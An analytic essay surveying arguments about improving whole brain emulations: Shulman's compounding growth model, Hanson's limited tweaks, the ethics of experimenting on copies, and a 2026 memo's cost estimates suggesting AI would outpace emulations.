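An emulation is a program, so its operators could save its state, copy it and return to it later. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes what this would allow even if nobody changed the brain. An employer could save an emulated worker's state regularly, find the moment when the worker was sharpest, and start every short job from a copy of that moment. Each copy would end with its job, so the employer wouldn't pay for hours when the worker was tired or bored. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Teachers could also give thousands of copies of one person different lessons, test them all, and start the next round from the copy that did best.

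Rewinding an emulation would make experiments more sensitive. A drug trial compares different people, who vary in age, health and how well they slept. With an emulation, researchers could run the same person on the same problem from the same saved state, once with a change to the brain and once without. They would still need to repeat the comparison on other problems, since a change might help with one and hinder another, but they would need far fewer runs than if they compared different people.

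They could also change things that no surgeon or drug can reach. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of making any chosen neuron fire at any time and setting the number of receptors on its surface to a level that genes never produce. Adding tissue would be easier too. A surgeon would have to restore the blood supply and weave long fibres from the new cells through the existing ones. In software, an engineer could add each new connection as an entry in a list, but would still have to know which entries to add.

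The thread predicts that people would run up to billions of such experiments cheaply and soon learn how the brain's structure produces its abilities. They would then design better parts. Employers would prefer workers with those parts, so brain-inspired AI would replace faithful copies almost as soon as the copies existed. The thread's author admits to relying on instinct for the step from experiments to better designs, and asks readers for evidence either way.

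Jonas and Kording could record and change every part of a microprocessor but still could not work out its algorithms, which is evidence against the idea that the same access to an emulation would reveal how the brain works. Someone who only wants a better emulation could still use trial and error, as Sotala proposes, if a test can show which copies have improved. Shulman suggests altering the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive, so the operators would have to delete most of the copies.

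### Shulman's growth model

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman (2008) explains how small improvements might compound. He imagines a project that has cut the cost of running an emulation below an engineer's wage, so it does best to employ emulated engineers. When these engineers make the emulation software more efficient, the same computers can run more of them, and they find the next improvement sooner.

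He defines s as the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on the design so far, h as the amount of hardware, and e as the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run but does not say how e depends on s, and the conclusion depends on that relationship. Suppose e = c × sᵖ, where c is a constant, and let s₀ be the initial level of knowledge.

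- If p = 1, then s = s₀ × exp(hct). This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.
- If p = ½, then √s = √s₀ + hct/2, so knowledge grows only with the square of time.
- If p = 2, then s = s₀ / (1 − hcs₀t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(hcs₀).

The table shows how different these are for a project that starts with 1,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers. It gives the number of researchers the project could later run on the same hardware.

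| e is proportional to | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 1,250 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| s | 1,649 | 2,718 | 148,413 |
| s² | 4,000 | Infinite | – |

An infinite workforce is impossible, so in the last case something outside the model would have to stop the growth within the year.

Shulman treats hardware as the most important factor. He says that improvement becomes very slow with too little hardware, and that ten times as much as steady growth requires would cause an immediate explosion. This is only partly true for the functions in the table, because ten times the hardware makes growth faster but doesn't change its type. If e is proportional to s, the doubling time falls from about eight months to 25 days. If e is proportional to √s, the project starts with 10,000 researchers and adds 50,000 a year, so growth is still linear.

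The model also assumes that there is always another improvement to find. Hanson, whose scenario Shulman was answering, expected engineers to cut the cost of emulations by several orders of magnitude quite easily and then to find further savings very hard. If e can never rise above some ceiling, s eventually grows linearly, whatever the initial value of p. The equation also treats a million researchers as a thousand times as productive as a thousand. But many of them would be copies of the same few people, with the same blind spots, and some experiments, such as testing whether an edited emulation can still learn a language, take a long time however many researchers are available.

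The main limitation of Shulman's equation for designing a better mind is that e measures how efficiently emulations run, not how well they think. The project could end up with a million copies of an engineer who is no cleverer than at the start. Shulman expects capabilities to improve too, but his equation includes only efficiency. These engineers might well design a better mind, but like Chalmers's emulated researchers, they could do so without using anything they had learned from their own brains.

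### Hanson's limited set of tweaks

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems", that people copy, speed up and put to work in enormous numbers but hardly redesign. Hanson expects people to build ems while brains are still poorly understood, so they will be unable to reorganise ems usefully beyond "a limited set of tweaks". Because brains become less flexible as they adapt to experience, he also expects ems to lose their jobs to younger ones after a few centuries of subjective time.

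Even a limited set of tweaks could make an em much more productive. In his discussion of wages, Hanson imagines a point at which 1,000 useful tweaks are available. If each made an em 0.1% more productive and the gains multiplied, the em would be about 2.7 times as productive. At 1% each, it would be about 21,000 times as productive. Real tweaks would interfere with one another, so neither figure is a forecast, but they show how much the total depends on the size of each gain.

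The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked Hanson's position in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He objected to the idea that engineers could make emulations thousands of times cheaper and yet be unable to improve them. The claim that engineers could make an emulated bird thousands of times more efficient without knowing how it works, he wrote, is much stronger than the claim that they could emulate a whole bird. He argued that anyone who could make an emulated person that much more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them, though he did not think upgrades would be easy. He listed the difficulty of modifying a brain without superhuman intelligence among the drawbacks of emulations.

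Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, and that the savings would come from leaving out the excess. A later estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* supports him. A simple simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. Updating each synapse only when a signal arrives would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster on the same hardware, and less precise arithmetic would roughly double the speed again, for a total speedup of 20 to 100 times. A programmer could make both changes without knowing what any neuron is for. A speedup of several thousand times, however, might require the understanding that Yudkowsky had in mind.

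Hanson's critics also point out how much change a brain can survive. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* mentions people whose brains still work after a stroke destroyed a small part of them, and some patients live fairly normal lives after surgeons have removed or disconnected half of the cortex. If brains are this robust, random edits should not always be disastrous, and breeding emulations by selecting the best performers might work. This robustness is a good reason to think that many edits would be safe to try, but a much weaker reason to think that many would help.

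The 2026 memo also suggests that the brain tolerates some kinds of error better than others. People who have lost a great deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the rules for passing signals from cell to cell seem to tolerate errors. The slower rules, by which connections change as a person learns, seem much more sensitive. A difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years. Many of the most attractive improvements, such as faster learning, would require changing these rules.

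That sensitivity could also help an engineer, because small changes can have large effects. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, argues that Hanson's tweaks would include everything psychiatric drugs now do, but much more precisely. A stimulant pill affects the whole brain and the heart, and people can become addicted to it. In an emulation, an engineer could apply the same effect to one small region, switch it off when needed, and reload a saved copy if something went wrong. Alexander compares this to changing the background colour of a web page, which people can usually do by trial and error without knowing the language the page is written in.

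He is probably right that such tweaks would work, since the drugs already do. But stimulants mainly help people concentrate. An em that never lost concentration would be an excellent employee, but it could not understand anything that its original couldn't. Hanson's critics have the better case about adjustments like these, which turn up or down something the brain already does, while Hanson has the better case about changes that need a new part or a new arrangement, as a much larger working memory probably would.

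### Experimenting on people

If emulations are conscious, improving them by trial and error means deliberately making damaged people and then deleting them. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had described a process without mentioning that it involved torture and murder. Hanson replied that he saw nothing obviously unethical in testing shortcuts on a willing volunteer, or on oneself.

Consent is harder to rely on in brain emulation than in an ordinary medical trial. The volunteer agrees before being copied, and the copy remembers agreeing. But a copy who wakes up confused or in pain may no longer want to take part, and may be too impaired to tell anyone.

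People also disagree about whether deleting a copy kills anybody. Hanson expects ems to think of a copy that ends after a short task as a part of their life that they have chosen not to remember. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about an imagined machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Just over a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

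These questions affect how fast anyone could improve an emulation. A law that gave emulations the rights of people would rule out most of the mass trials, and an engineer who didn't understand the brain would have few other ways to improve one. Competition, however, would encourage risky changes. Shulman expects that if a small gain in productivity let one group of emulations outgrow all the others, groups would adopt changes that raised output even at some risk of insanity or altered values. The emulations most willing to experiment on themselves would also tend to be those least troubled by the casualties, so few of the first to change might be cautious.

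Alexander fears that employers would control their workers' simulated stimulants and reward centres, so that the workers could never think about anything except their task. Such a mind would score well on any test of productivity, but hardly anybody would call it better. An engineer who selects copies by their output therefore needs another way to check what has happened to the person.

### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

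Hanson's society of ems depends on emulation arriving well before human-level AI of any other kind. In *The Age of Em* he expected ems to appear perhaps within a century, when AI would be less than halfway to human abilities. According to Alexander, Hanson based the AI forecast on informal conversations with AI experts, who told him that their fields had covered about 5–10% of the distance to human level in the past twenty years. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

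Alexander objected that AI researchers in published surveys generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. Hanson had dismissed these surveys as unreliable, but for the date of emulation he cited a few hopeful articles by futurists and no neuroscientists. Alexander also expected engineers to develop their own technology before they understood the biology, as they usually do. For example, they built cars by working out how combustion engines behave, without making mechanical copies of muscle proteins. The next ten years went as Alexander expected, since language models now prove famous theorems while the best simulated worm still can't learn.

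The most cited AI researchers in one survey put little faith in emulation. The survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, let participants choose several lines of research that might contribute most to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on Bostrom's book, reports that whole brain emulation was chosen by 46% of participants who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by 0% of those drawn from the 100 most cited authors in AI. The two groups gave very similar answers about the other approaches.

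A serious attempt at emulation might also lead to a competing kind of AI, if AI developers used the partial results before the emulation was finished. They might, for example, train a network to imitate recorded brain activity without copying any of the wiring. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a research project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

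Partial results from brain emulation research could plausibly help AI developers, but nobody has yet seen them help much, and how much developers would gain is uncertain. The brain's layout evolved to suit the behaviour of real neurons, so it may be of little use in a network of artificial neurons that behave differently. The history of convolutional networks and language models also suggests that a lack of better brain maps has not held developers back.

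In a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes says that, knowing only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would guess that it would do more harm than good. But he makes an exception for mapping whole brains, and some mapping projects are among the things he is most enthusiastic about. Elsewhere he argues that a connectome would be especially useful for understanding instincts, such as the ones that make people care about each other. The argument against mapping is that the same map might help someone work out the cortex's learning algorithms, which AI developers would want more. If Byrnes is right about where a map helps most, the designer of a new mind would learn more from it about what people want than about how to make the mind cleverer.

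In a chapter on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) decline to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps can be improbable even if each step is probable. Emulation-first is such a story, since it requires good enough scans, accurate models of cells, affordable hardware, AI that stays behind in the meantime, and partial results that don't help AI catch up. If each of these had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 33% chance, and 80% now looks far too high for the last two. Muehlhauser and Salamon defend the broader claim that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow.

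### The price of an emulated person

The 2026 memo contains the most detailed argument that an improved emulation could not compete with AI. Anthropic's Claude helped write it and produced most of the appendices where the cost calculations appear, so the figures are best treated as rough.

The memo estimates that a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, fewer than the 10¹⁵ synapses often quoted. A program that simulates them has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, which takes 3 to 5 petabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. The memo concludes that one emulation running at normal speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Storing 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 of them, so most of the memo's range would require compressing the data. Nvidia's newer B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so about 10,000 to 17,000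 of those would have enough memory without compression.

Speed has a separate limit, because the program must recalculate every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At N times normal speed, each step can last 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds. Five times normal speed allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves time for the chips to exchange signals, but ten times allows only 10. The memo therefore puts the maximum at about five times human speed. Buying more chips would allow higher speeds, since each chip would handle fewer neurons, but only up to a point. At a hundred times normal speed, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between chips and back.

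The participants in the 2008 debate imagined much faster and more numerous emulations. Shulman asked Hanson to consider emulated researchers who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, which is about 110,000 times human speed. At five times human speed, the same study would take twenty years. He also expected a government to be able to run many millions of copies. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that would be enough for 2,000 emulations.

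The comparison is a little unfair to Shulman, because his model begins only when an emulation has become cheaper than an engineer. At $2 an hour per chip for 20,000 chips, an hour of the emulation's work costs $40,000 at normal speed and $8,000 at five times normal speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, according to the memo, so the emulation's cost would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 before Shulman's feedback loop could start. An emulation that cost $200 an hour would use 100 chips, and the same 40 million chips could then run 400,000 researchers. They would greatly increase research capacity, unless AI had already taken over the work.

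Trial and error would also be expensive at the memo's prices. Suppose an edit raises an emulation's scores by 1 percentage point on average, but its effect varies by about 10 percentage points from problem to problem. Researchers would need about 800 problems to detect the gain reliably with standard statistical methods. If each problem took the emulation an hour, testing that one edit would cost between $6 million and $32 million. Researchers could reject most bad edits after a few problems, but nobody could afford the billions of experiments that *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* describes.

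The first human emulation also seems a long way off. Writing for Asimov Press, Schons guessed that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He allowed for ten times the cost and a further 20 to 50 years for the human one. According to the memo, even this seems to mean a generic brain with fixed connections, which could not learn, rather than a copy of a particular person. Scanning one brain with the cheapest method in the memo, which swells the tissue until ordinary microscopes can see its synapses, would occupy about 16,000 microscopes for a year. The process destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had failed to record some important molecule could not scan that brain again.

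The memo's author expects AI that matches people at most work within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Such AI could speed up the rest of the project, but researchers would still have to wait for laboratory neurons to mature, which takes one to three months per batch, and for scans of mice and then of a person. The author estimates that the rest of the project would take six months at the very best, and more probably over a year. By then, AI systems would have improved further and would be cheaper to run than the emulation.

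An emulation that people gradually made more intelligent would face the same rivals. It could catch up only if everyone stopped improving AI, which is unlikely without a global moratorium, according to the memo. The memo adds that small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and that making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change. Its effects would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose architecture was chosen by its designers.

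The cost estimate is the assumption most likely to be wrong. It is based on a simulation that divides each neuron into five compartments and models the electrical activity in each. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match what the brain does, several hundred times fewer than in the memo's estimate. If someone could cut the computation and memory a thousandfold, an emulation would need about 20 chips and cost $40 an hour, much less than the professional it replaced. The memo discusses one way to do this, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. According to the memo, this would probably work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour but probably not for months or years. Such a network would no longer simulate anyone's neurons. It would be closer to brain-inspired AI, which is where *Should We Shred Whole-Brain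 Emulation?* expected emulations to end up anyway.

The memo also compares emulations with AI by the cost of an hour's work, which leaves out how little data people need to learn. That could matter in a field with few examples. But an AI system has to learn a subject only once, because its developers can then copy it, so the emulations' advantage in learning would have to be very large to make up for the difference in price.

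The claim that an emulation would be hard to improve is less certain. The memo assumes that advanced AI would help with scanning the brain and modeling neurons. The same AI could presumably help engineers work out what the emulated brain was doing and which changes would be safe, which might make an emulation fairly easy to improve. But that AI would already be better than people at such research, and would have reached that level without starting from an emulation.
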